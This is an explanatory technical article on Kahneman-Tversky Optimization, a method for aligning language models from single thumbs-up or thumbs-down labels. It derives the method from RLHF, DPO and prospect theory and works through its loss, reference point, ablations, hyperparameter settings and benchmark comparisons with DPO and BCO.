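# Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO): training language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels

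## Background: learning from human feedback, and prospect theory

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a method for training a language model on human feedback that labels one response at a time with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, from Stanford University and the company Contextual AI, introduced it in *KTO*, which they posted in February 2024 and presented at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky because it is based on their model of how people value gains and losses.

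### From predicting text to learning from feedback

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

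A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.09. For a response of several hundred tokens, the product is so close to zero that engineers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Researchers call a model a *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses. Training on feedback means raising the probability of some responses and lowering that of others.

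Two stages usually come first. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to make each next token in a huge body of text as probable as possible. The resulting model can continue a document, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later stages, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

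The second stage, supervised finetuning (SFT), is more next-token prediction, but on prompts paired with good responses. It teaches the model to imitate. It gives no direct information about what to avoid, and it works token by token, whereas people mostly judge a response as a whole. Hence a third stage, in which the model learns from judgments of complete responses. Before it starts, developers usually set aside a frozen copy of the finetuned model, the *reference model*, against which they measure every later change. (Many current recipes add yet another stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. KTO grew out of the stage before that.)

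### RLHF: a reward model and a leash

The best-known way to carry out the third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The finetuned model first generates two responses to the same prompt, and a human labeler picks the better one. The preferred response $y_w$ and the dispreferred response $y_l$ form a *preference pair*.

To turn choices into numbers, RLHF typically borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

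$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance is 50% with no gap, about 73% with a gap of 1, and about 88% with a gap of 2. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the gap, and so the chance, unchanged.

Nobody can read off the hidden scores, so developers train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to estimate them. They do this by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs, which pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. Then they train the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximize

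$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and it is easiest to understand by way of a quantity that runs through all the methods here, the *implied reward*:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

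The implied reward is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. If training doubles a response's probability from 1% to 2%, the implied reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and if training halves the probability, it is about −0.69. The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses the natural logarithm instead of base 2.

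The KL divergence is the average implied reward over responses that the policy itself produces. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. If the policy gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is $0.8 \log 1.6 + 0.2 \log 0.4$, or about 0.19 nats. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise, because the policy produces responses with positive implied reward more often than the reference model does.

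*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from that text can get high scores for bad responses. Without the penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

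Training this way is complicated and often unstable. It is also slow, because the policy has to generate fresh responses throughout training. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* that the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), keeps up to four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a network that predicts future reward.

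### DPO: the same goal without the reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets rid of much of this with a piece of algebra. The RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any reward function $r$, the best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Writing $Z(x)$ for the rescaling factor and solving for the reward gives

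$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In practice $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both members of a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula only uses the difference between their scores. It cancels. What remains is a loss function, a quantity for training to make small, that contains no reward model:

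$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_w - u_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $u_w$ is the implied reward of the preferred response, $u_l$ is that of the dispreferred one, and the average is over the collected pairs. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implied rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and, after some training, the implied reward is 2 for the preferred response and −1 for the other, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.3 and the loss has dropped to about 0.55. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with the largest weight on pairs that the implied rewards still rank incorrectly.

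So DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. It is an *offline* method, which learns from a fixed set of responses, while RLHF as described above is *online* and learns from new responses that the policy generates during training. DPO still needs the reference model and the preference pairs. It cannot easily drop the pairs because, in the derivation, the term $Z(x)$ disappears only when one response's score is subtracted from another's.

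### Pairs and single labels

The documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's training library, gives a minimal example of the two kinds of data, using the prompt "The sky is".

| Kind of feedback | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Preference pair | chosen: "blue"; rejected: "green" |
| Binary label | response: "blue"; label: true |

A binary label marks a single response, taken alone, as desirable or undesirable. Preference pairs are easy to convert into such labels, and Hugging Face's library does it automatically. According to *KTO Trainer*, its page on the KTO implementation, the chosen response becomes a "true" example and the rejected one a "false" example. But this assumes something the labeler never said, since someone who picks the better of two excellent answers has not called the other one bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues convert pairs this way in their own experiments and call the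 assumption naive.

Turning thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels into preference pairs is harder than the reverse. A pair requires two responses to the same prompt, which feedback from real users seldom includes. Jung and colleagues imagine a deployed model that writes well and codes badly. Its thumbs-up would be mostly on writing prompts and its thumbs-down mostly on coding prompts, so few prompts would have both.

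Pairs therefore have to be made on purpose, and that costs money. Lambert describes the process of buying them from a data vendor: agreeing on long instructions for labelers, taking weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks, and throwing out a good part of the early batches. About $500,000 counts as a *smaller* contract. Specialist subjects make it worse. In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Ethayarajh's announcement of the method for Contextual AI, the example is a pair of responses about the state of the Italian economy, which only a professional can rank. Single labels, by contrast, pile up in the ordinary course of business. The announcement suggests marking a customer conversation as desirable if it ended in a sale. (That is a crude signal, since people buy things in spite of bad answers and decline to buy after good ones, but there is plenty of it.)

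The scarcity argument was stronger in early 2024 than it is now. Lambert notes that language models now produce preference judgments far more cheaply than people do, and that these synthetic pairs do about as well as human ones in academic studies. For mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. But frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, so the cost of pairs still matters where the judgments have to come from people.

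### Prospect theory

The other half of KTO's background is prospect theory, which describes how people choose between risky options. Kahneman and Tversky first published it in 1979, and KTO draws on the revised version in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992). They proposed it as an alternative to expected utility theory, the standard account in economics, in which a person weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. People depart from that account in systematic ways, three of which matter for KTO.

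In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, typically what they have now, and not as final levels of wealth. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, participants considered a bet with even chances of losing $20 or winning $50. They then said how large the win would have to be to keep the bet equally attractive if the possible loss grew to $50. The median answer was $112, so it took $62 of extra winnings to offset $30 of extra loss. The experimenters also posed the problem with $70 added to every amount, so that all the outcomes were gains. In that version, it took only $29 more in the larger prize to offset a $30 cut in the smaller one. The differences between the stated amounts were the same in both problems, but only the first included losses.

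That example also shows *loss aversion*, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size. The remaining regularity is *diminishing sensitivity*, which means that a change matters less the further it is from the reference point. Going from $0 to $100 feels like a bigger gain than going from $1,000 to $1,100.

A single curve, the *value function*, captures all three. Let $d = z - z_0$ be the distance of an outcome $z$ from the reference point $z_0$, positive for a gain and negative for a loss. Then

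$$v = \begin{cases} d^{\,\alpha} & \text{for a gain } (d \ge 0) \\ -\lambda\,|d|^{\,\alpha} & \text{for a loss } (d < 0) \end{cases}$$

An exponent $\alpha$ below 1 makes the curve flatten in both directions, which is diminishing sensitivity. A multiplier $\lambda$ above 1 makes the curve steeper for losses. Tversky and Kahneman estimated both numbers from the choices of 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions at a computer choosing between bets and sure amounts of money. They fitted the curve to each student separately and found a median $\alpha$ of 0.88 and a median $\lambda$ of 2.25.

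An even bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $100 on tails has an expected value of zero. With the median parameters and a reference point of zero, the gain is worth $100^{0.88} \approx 57.5$ and the loss $-2.25 \times 57.5 \approx -129.5$, for an average of about −36. Turning the bet down is worth 0, so a person with this value function refuses it.

That calculation leaves out the second component of prospect theory, a *weighting function*, which replaces probabilities with decision weights because people tend to overweight small chances and underweight moderate and large ones. Including it makes little difference here. With the median estimates, the two 50% chances become weights of about 0.42 for the gain and 0.45 for the loss, and the total comes to roughly −35.

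The exact numbers are less reliable than the shape of the value function. For a possible loss of $100, the median value function alone implies that the win would have to be about $251 for the bet to be acceptable, but the students' median answer was $202. Individuals also varied, and Tversky and Kahneman put more emphasis on the qualitative pattern than on the parameter estimates.

Ethayarajh and colleagues keep the value function but drop the weighting function, arguing that people never see a language model's full probability distribution. (*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) later restored the weighting function.) KTO uses the implied reward, measured in nats, instead of dollars. A response counts as a gain if training has raised its log-probability by more than a reference amount, and as a loss otherwise. The natural reference point for money is zero dollars won or lost,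 but KTO's designers had to choose one for responses.

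## The KTO loss, step by step

KTO treats each labeled response as an outcome with some value to a person, and training raises the average value over the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues base the loss function on the 1992 value function, replacing the parts that do not suit a language model.

### From the value function to the loss

The power curve $d^{\alpha}$ goes first, because it is numerically awkward. Its slope is $\alpha d^{\alpha-1}$, which grows without limit as $d$ approaches zero. Zero is exactly where KTO starts, since the policy and the reference model are then identical and every implied reward is zero. The replacement is the logistic function $\sigma$, the same S-shaped curve as in DPO and the Bradley-Terry model. Like the power curve, it is steepest at the reference point and flattens in both directions, but its slope is finite everywhere and its output stays between 0 and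 1. (At the reference point it equals 0.5 instead of 0. This is harmless, since adding a constant to every value does not change which policy is best.)

KTO replaces dollars with the implied reward, $r_\theta(x,y)$. It has no second response to cancel the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, as DPO does, so it omits the term. The first version of the paper assumed that these terms average to zero over prompts. So although KTO takes its reward from the RLHF objective, it is not mathematically equivalent to that objective, whereas DPO is.

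KTO drops the exponent $\alpha$ along with the power curve, so $\beta$ controls how soon the value flattens by multiplying the distance from the reference point. With $\beta = 0.1$, a liked response reaches 95% of its maximum value about 30 nats above the reference point. With $\beta = 1$, it takes only about 3 nats. In the lecture slides *Human-Aware Losses for Alignment*, Ethayarajh describes $\beta$ as the control for risk aversion, because a curve that flattens early gives little extra credit for large gains.

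The last change is to the loss-aversion multiplier $\lambda$. KTO has two weights in its place, $\lambda_D$ for desirable responses and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. Writing $z_0$ for the reference point, the value of a response is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

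and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

where $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights applies. Subtracting the value from $\lambda_y$ turns something to maximize into something to minimize, with a floor of zero. For a desirable response, the loss falls as the implied reward rises above $z_0$. For an undesirable response the sign inside $\sigma$ is reversed, so the loss falls as the implied reward drops below $z_0$.

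The weights depend on the label, whereas $\lambda$ in prospect theory applies only to outcomes below the reference point. A liked response has weight $\lambda_D$ even if its reward is below $z_0$.

### The reference point, in theory and in practice

In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. This choice reflects the idea that a person judges a response against everything else they have seen from the model, whereas DPO compares it with one other response. A liked response then counts as a gain only if training has raised its log-probability more than that of the policy's typical output.

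Measuring the divergence properly would mean sampling new responses from the policy at every step, and KTO would no longer be an offline method. KTO's implementation makes do with the training batch. It pairs each prompt with a response that belongs to a different prompt, so that a question about French history might get a recipe for pancakes. It then computes the implied reward of each mismatched pair and averages over the $m$ pairs in the batch:

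$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{j} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{j} \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad j \neq i$$

Here $y_j$ is the response borrowed from another prompt. All the examples in the batch share the same $\hat z_0$. Its value depends on the policy's parameters, but training treats it as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that letting the gradient through made training much less stable.

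This estimate of the divergence is biased because it averages over mismatched responses from the data set, which answer other questions, rather than over responses the policy would produce for the given prompt. As the policy gets better at fitting answers to questions, a pancake recipe may well become less likely as a reply about French history, even while the true divergence grows. The average can then be negative, which a KL divergence never is, so KTO clamps it at zero. The clamp also introduces bias, because if the batch averages scatter evenly around zero, raising the negative ones to zero makes the estimate too high on average.

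### A worked example

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, both weights equal 1, and the batch has four examples. If the mismatched pairs have implied rewards of 4, 1, 3 and 0, their average is 2, so $\hat z_0 = 2$.

One of the actual responses in the batch has an implied reward of 5, so the policy is about 148 times as likely to produce it as the reference model is. If its label is thumbs-up, its value is $\sigma(0.1 \times (5-2)) = \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, and its loss is $1 - 0.574 = 0.426$. If its label is thumbs-down, its value is $\sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.426$, and its loss is 0.574. At the start of training, both losses would have been 0.5.

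A liked response with an implied reward of 1 has become 2.7 times as likely as it was, but it is still below the reference point. Its loss is 0.525, which means that the policy has got worse on it by this measure.

### The gradient

Because $\hat z_0$ is a constant as far as training is concerned, the gradient of the loss on one example is short. Writing $z = r_\theta(x,y) - z_0$,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \pm\, \lambda_y\, \beta\, \sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

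with a minus sign for desirable responses and a plus sign for undesirable ones. Since training moves against the gradient, it pushes the probability of a liked response up and that of a disliked response down. The middle factor, $\sigma(\beta z)(1-\sigma(\beta z))$, determines how hard. It is largest at the reference point, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks toward zero on both sides.

In the example above, $\beta z = 0.3$ and the factor is 0.244, close to its maximum. If the implied reward were 62 instead of 5, $\beta z$ would be 6 and the factor about 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, so the response would have almost no further influence on training. This seems reasonable for a liked response, since the policy has already learned it. But the factor is equally small for a liked response at an implied reward of −58, which the policy has made vastly less likely, and for a *disliked* response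 at 62. KTO therefore learns very little from examples that the policy gets badly wrong, which may be useful if the label is a mistake and is harmful if it is not.

An implied reward of 62 can come from modest changes to each token's probability, because the implied reward is a sum over tokens. A 300-token response reaches 62 if each token becomes about 23% more likely on average. For the same change per token, long responses therefore reach the flat part of the curve sooner than short ones.

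### What the reference point does for training

Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that if the policy raises the probability of a liked response in a blunt way that also raises the probability of other responses, $z_0$ rises too and the loss does not improve. To lower the loss, the policy has to learn what makes that particular response good.

The arithmetic supports this claim for the loss. If every implied reward in the example goes up by 10, including those of the mismatched pairs, the liked response's reward rises from 5 to 15 and $\hat z_0$ rises from 2 to 12, so the loss stays at 0.426. If only the liked response's reward goes up by 10, the loss falls to 0.214.

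But gradient descent uses only the gradient of the loss, and no gradient flows through $\hat z_0$. After the blunt increase, the distance $z$ is still 3, so the next update pushes the liked response up just as hard as before. That update does not penalize the rise in the mismatched pairs. Most of the pressure to discriminate must therefore come from the disliked examples. The blunt increase raised their probabilities too, and training pushes them back down.

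A more modest explanation is that $z_0$ keeps the data on the steep part of the curve. If all the implied rewards rose by 60 and the reference point stayed at zero, both liked and disliked responses would land on the flat part and training would stall. Moving the reference point with the rewards keeps the gradients from vanishing. This fits a remark in the first version of the paper that the term serves purely to control how saturated the loss is.

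The protection is also one-sided. Suppose every implied reward in the example falls by 10. The mismatched average is now −8, but the clamp holds $\hat z_0$ at zero. For a disliked response whose reward has fallen from 5 to −5, the loss drops from 0.574 to 0.378, although the policy has learned nothing specific about that response. Without the clamp, the loss would not have changed. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and note that saturation comes faster in this direction.

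Jung and colleagues use a different reference point in Binary Classifier Optimization, their method for binary labels. They average the implied rewards of the liked responses and of the disliked ones, and take the midpoint. If the averages are 3 and −1, the reference point is 1. The midpoint can be negative, needs no mismatched pairs, and always lies between the two averages. They chose it because their loss is an upper bound on DPO's, and for any given pair of responses, the midpoint gives the tightest bound of any reference point. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, argue that this reduces the bias of KTO's estimate. When one label is much more common, an average over the mixed batch drifts toward the larger group, so they keep a separate running average for each label.

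### Removing parts of the loss

To find out which parts of the loss matter, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with several altered versions of it. Each run started from Zephyr-β-SFT, a finetuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B, and made one pass over UltraFeedback, a data set of synthetic feedback. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

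| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned model, before KTO | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Concave curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Fixing the reference point at zero lowers the score on each test by about 4 points, so $z_0$ makes a real but moderate contribution, consistent with the modest role described for it. The paper's table has no error bars, which makes a gap of this size less certain than the larger gaps below it.

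The shape of the curve makes a bigger difference. The concave version minimizes $-\log \sigma(\cdot)$ instead of $1 - \sigma(\cdot)$. The two behave alike on the good side of the reference point, but the concave version never flattens on the bad side. For a liked response 60 nats below $z_0$, its gradient is about 400 times as large as standard KTO's. This change removes most of the gain on GSM8K and leaves the BBH score lower than before training, so ignoring the hardest examples helped, at least on this data.

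The straight line removes the flattening on both sides. Every example then pushes the policy equally hard, however far it has already moved, and the reference point no longer has any effect, because subtracting a constant from a straight line does not change its slope. Nothing stops the policy from driving disliked responses toward zero probability. The BBH score falls to 6.1, but the same model scores 42.0 on GSM8K and 57.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which standard KTO scores 58.6. Since the other scores largely hold up, the BBH failure may have more to do with the form of the answers than with a general loss of ability.

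The concave version beat standard KTO on TydiQA, which tests question answering in many languages. It scored 36.6, while standard KTO scored 31.2, below the model's 36.3 before training. Standard KTO has the highest average over all six benchmarks in the comparison, at 39.9. The version without the reference point averaged 38.1, the concave version 36.4 and the linear version 29.7. A version that needs no reference model, with $\lambda_D$ raised to 1.75, averaged 38.8, close enough to standard KTO to be worth considering when memory is limited.

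### Settings in practice

A user of KTO has to choose the two weights, $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate. The weights matter most when one label is much rarer than the other, as is likely with feedback from real users. Writing $n_D$ and $n_U$ for the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping

$$\frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \in \left[1, \tfrac{3}{2}\right]$$

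with one of the weights set to 1. For 1,000 good responses and 10,000 bad ones, $\lambda_U$ is 1 and $\lambda_D$ is between 10 and 15. Each good response then pushes at least ten times as hard, which balances the totals but cannot supply the variety of 9,000 missing examples.

The range comes from experiments. A ratio of 4:3 worked best on imbalanced data from a mixture of three public feedback data sets, whichever label was rarer, while 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. Hugging Face recommends 1:1 to 4:3 for its TRL library, which would put $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 13.3 in the same example. Both ranges lean slightly toward the good responses. When avoiding bad output matters most, the first version of the paper suggests raising $\lambda_U$ above 1 instead.

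The paper and the library both set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a lower $\beta$ and more passes over the data if KTO underfits, leaving too many hard examples unlearned. A lower $\beta$ widens the steep part of the curve, so fewer examples fall outside it.

Batch size matters more for KTO than for DPO because the batch supplies the reference point. The TRL library does not allow a batch of one, since there would be no other prompt to borrow a response from. Hugging Face advises at least 4 examples per step on each device, and between 16 and 128 in total for each update of the model. A large total does not make up for a small step, because a device that processes two examples at a time uses only two mismatched pairs for each estimate of $z_0$. The library must also read the data in a fixed order, since it prepares the mismatched pairs in advance from neighboring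 examples. It logs the estimate of $z_0$ during training, so a user can check whether the estimate is stuck at zero.

Sources disagree on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend $5 \times 10^{-6}$ with $\beta$ at 0.1, and the sample command in *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, the code library that grew out of the paper, uses the same values. In the 2026 documentation for TRL, Hugging Face advises staying at or below $1 \times 10^{-6}$, TRL's default, for most models at $\beta = 0.1$, and using a lower rate if $\beta$ is smaller. Hugging Face treats $5 \times 10^{-6}$ as the upper end of the usable range, and for small data sets it suggests more passes over the data rather than a higher rate.

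KTO can run on only one kind of label. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried it with only good responses, the same data that supervised finetuning would use. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks, almost the same as finetuning's 29.7. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it did slightly better, at 31.1. Hugging Face reports that some users have also succeeded with only bad responses, but advises a conservative learning rate. The caution makes sense because with only bad responses, every update pushes probabilities down, and the clamp lets the loss improve even if the policy is just making everything in the data less likely.

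## KTO compared with DPO and RLHF

In experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO did about as well as DPO on the same data, and sometimes better. They had expected KTO to need more data, because they regarded a thumbs-up as a weaker signal than a comparison. Later evaluations by other researchers have given less favorable and more mixed results.

### The 2024 experiments

The main comparison covered four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained them on a mixture of three public feedback data sets. DPO used preference pairs, and KTO used the same pairs split into single labeled responses. GPT-4 then compared each model's answer with the data set's target response for finetuning. A model's *win rate* is the share of these comparisons it won.

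After supervised finetuning, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every model size. Without it, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, though the difference was significant only at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the two did not differ significantly on Pythia. Response length may partly explain the gap on Llama, because DPO without finetuning made the models ramble and invent further turns of the conversation, whereas KTO kept the average length roughly constant. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO was the only method tested that did about as well alone as it did after finetuning.

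KTO's most striking lead over DPO was on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Starting from the same finetuned Mistral model as in the ablations, KTO reached 53.5% and DPO 40.0%. The model had scored 39.0% before either method was applied, so the gap partly reflects how little DPO improved the model in that run. KTO also led on the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, 52.6 to 44.1, but trailed on multilingual question answering, 31.2 to 36.5.

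Since all of this data started out as pairs, KTO might have benefited from the pairing without using it explicitly. To check, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good responses when training Llama-7B and gave the remaining ones more weight to compensate. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full data. They also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant with only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. KTO's win rate was 63.1%, against 60.0% for DPO with all the pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the safer conclusion is that KTO matched DPO with much less data.

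KTO's lead over DPO was larger when humans judged the responses than when GPT-4 did. Paid annotators compared each method's OpenAssistant responses with the finetuning targets 214 times. KTO won 72.9% of its comparisons and DPO won 62.1%, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant. The annotators skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding, so their result applies to general conversation.

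Most runs in these experiments used DPO's default learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for every method, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's optimal rate. If anything, this handicapped KTO, but the results don't show how the methods compare when each uses its best learning rate.

The paper also does not show how KTO compares with full online RLHF. Instead, it used a variant of PPO that had no reward model and never sampled new responses. This variant trained on the fixed data set, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every dispreferred one. Although crude, it matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B.

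### Does KTO ignore bad labels?

One explanation Ethayarajh and colleagues offer is that real feedback is noisy and KTO avoids fitting the noise. For example, suppose the policy strongly disagrees with a pair's labels, giving the preferred response an implied reward of $u_w = -60$ and the other $u_l = 60$. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(\beta(u_l - u_w))$. With $\beta = 0.1$ this is $\sigma(12)$, or almost exactly 1, double the weight every pair has at the start of training. In KTO, with the reference point at zero, the gradient factor of each response falls to about a hundredth of its starting value. This helps if the label is wrong, but if the example is merely hard, KTO underfits it, while DPO continues to give it a high weight.

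The argument holds only if the implied rewards are large, though. For a response 5 nats on the wrong side of the reference point, the factor is still 94% of its maximum, so a mislabeled example there counts almost as much as a correct one. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that rewards tend to be much smaller under KTO than under DPO, which makes it unclear how often the protection applies. The ablation that stopped the curve from flattening on the bad side did lower scores on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, as the noise explanation would predict. The 2024 experiments do not include a direct test, which would flip a known share of the labels and compare how much each method's performance drops.

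### Contradictory labels

People also disagree, and here the theory gives exact predictions. Suppose there are two possible answers to a prompt, A and B, and 60% of annotators prefer A. DPO reaches its minimum when

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, in favor of the majority's choice. But if the reference model made B 100 times as likely as A, the trained policy would still make B about 1.7 times as likely. The majority would have to exceed about 61% before DPO's best policy made A more likely than B.

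If 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, splitting their judgments into single labels for KTO gives A 60 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, and B the reverse. With equal weights on good and bad labels, opposing labels partly cancel, leaving a net 20 pushes up for A and 20 down for B. This holds wherever the two answers are on KTO's value curve, because all labels on the same answer share the same gradient factor.

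In the 2024 version of the paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues claimed that the optimal KTO policy would therefore always produce A. The current version keeps that wording in its main text, but its appendix restates and proves a weaker theorem, that a KTO update raises the odds of A relative to B. KTO still differs from DPO, which stops raising those odds once they have grown 58-fold, but the weaker theorem does not guarantee that A becomes more likely than B. KTO's updates shrink as the answers move away from the reference point, so a policy that starts out favoring B by 100 to 1 could still favor B when training ends.

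Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that letting the majority win outright conflicts with many theories of fairness. If the 40% are a group of users with different needs, a policy that still gives their answer some probability may be better.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung and colleagues have a simpler explanation of why single labels work, which does not involve prospect theory. Think of the policy as a classifier that sorts responses into good and bad, using $\beta$ times the implied reward as its score. Write $a$ for the score of the preferred response in a pair and $b$ for the score of the other. The ordinary classification loss on the two is $\log(1+e^{-a}) + \log(1+e^{b})$, and the DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{b-a})$. Multiplying out the classification terms gives

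$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b}) = 1 + e^{b-a} + e^{-a} + e^{b} \;>\; 1 + e^{b-a}$$

The classification loss is always larger than the DPO loss, so a policy that makes the classification loss small also has a small DPO loss. But each term of the classification loss involves only one response, so training doesn't require paired responses.

The bound can be loose. If the good response scores 4.2 and the bad one 3.9, the DPO loss is 0.55 but the classification loss is 3.93, because the classifier assigns the bad response a high probability of being good. Subtracting the midpoint, 4.05, from both scores leaves the DPO loss unchanged and reduces the classification loss to 1.24. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) uses a midpoint reference for this purpose.

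KTO has no such guarantee, because its loss curve flattens out. With both weights at 1, its loss on the two halves of a pair can never exceed 2, whereas the DPO loss grows without limit as the ranking gets worse. The same flattening may protect KTO from bad labels.

In experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, Jung and colleagues found that KTO improved on finetuning but generally fell short of DPO on two preference data sets, UltraFeedback and Capybara. BCO roughly matched DPO. They also used HelpSteer2, in which annotators rate individual responses on a five-point scale. They counted only the top rating as a thumbs-up, which made about 39% of the labels positive, and the rest as thumbs-down. This is a fairer test of learning from single labels than splitting preference pairs. KTO beat DPO only on the smaller models, while BCO beat DPO on all four models.

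They then used HelpSteer2 to train two models that already followed instructions, and ran them on standard chat benchmarks. In both benchmarks below, a language model judges responses against those of a fixed baseline model. The AlpacaEval scores include a correction for response length.

| Method | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
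| Before training | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

On Llama, KTO raised the AlpacaEval score about half as much as DPO did. On Qwen, KTO lowered it by about 3 points. The Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about 2 points either way, so the differences between DPO and KTO there mean little.

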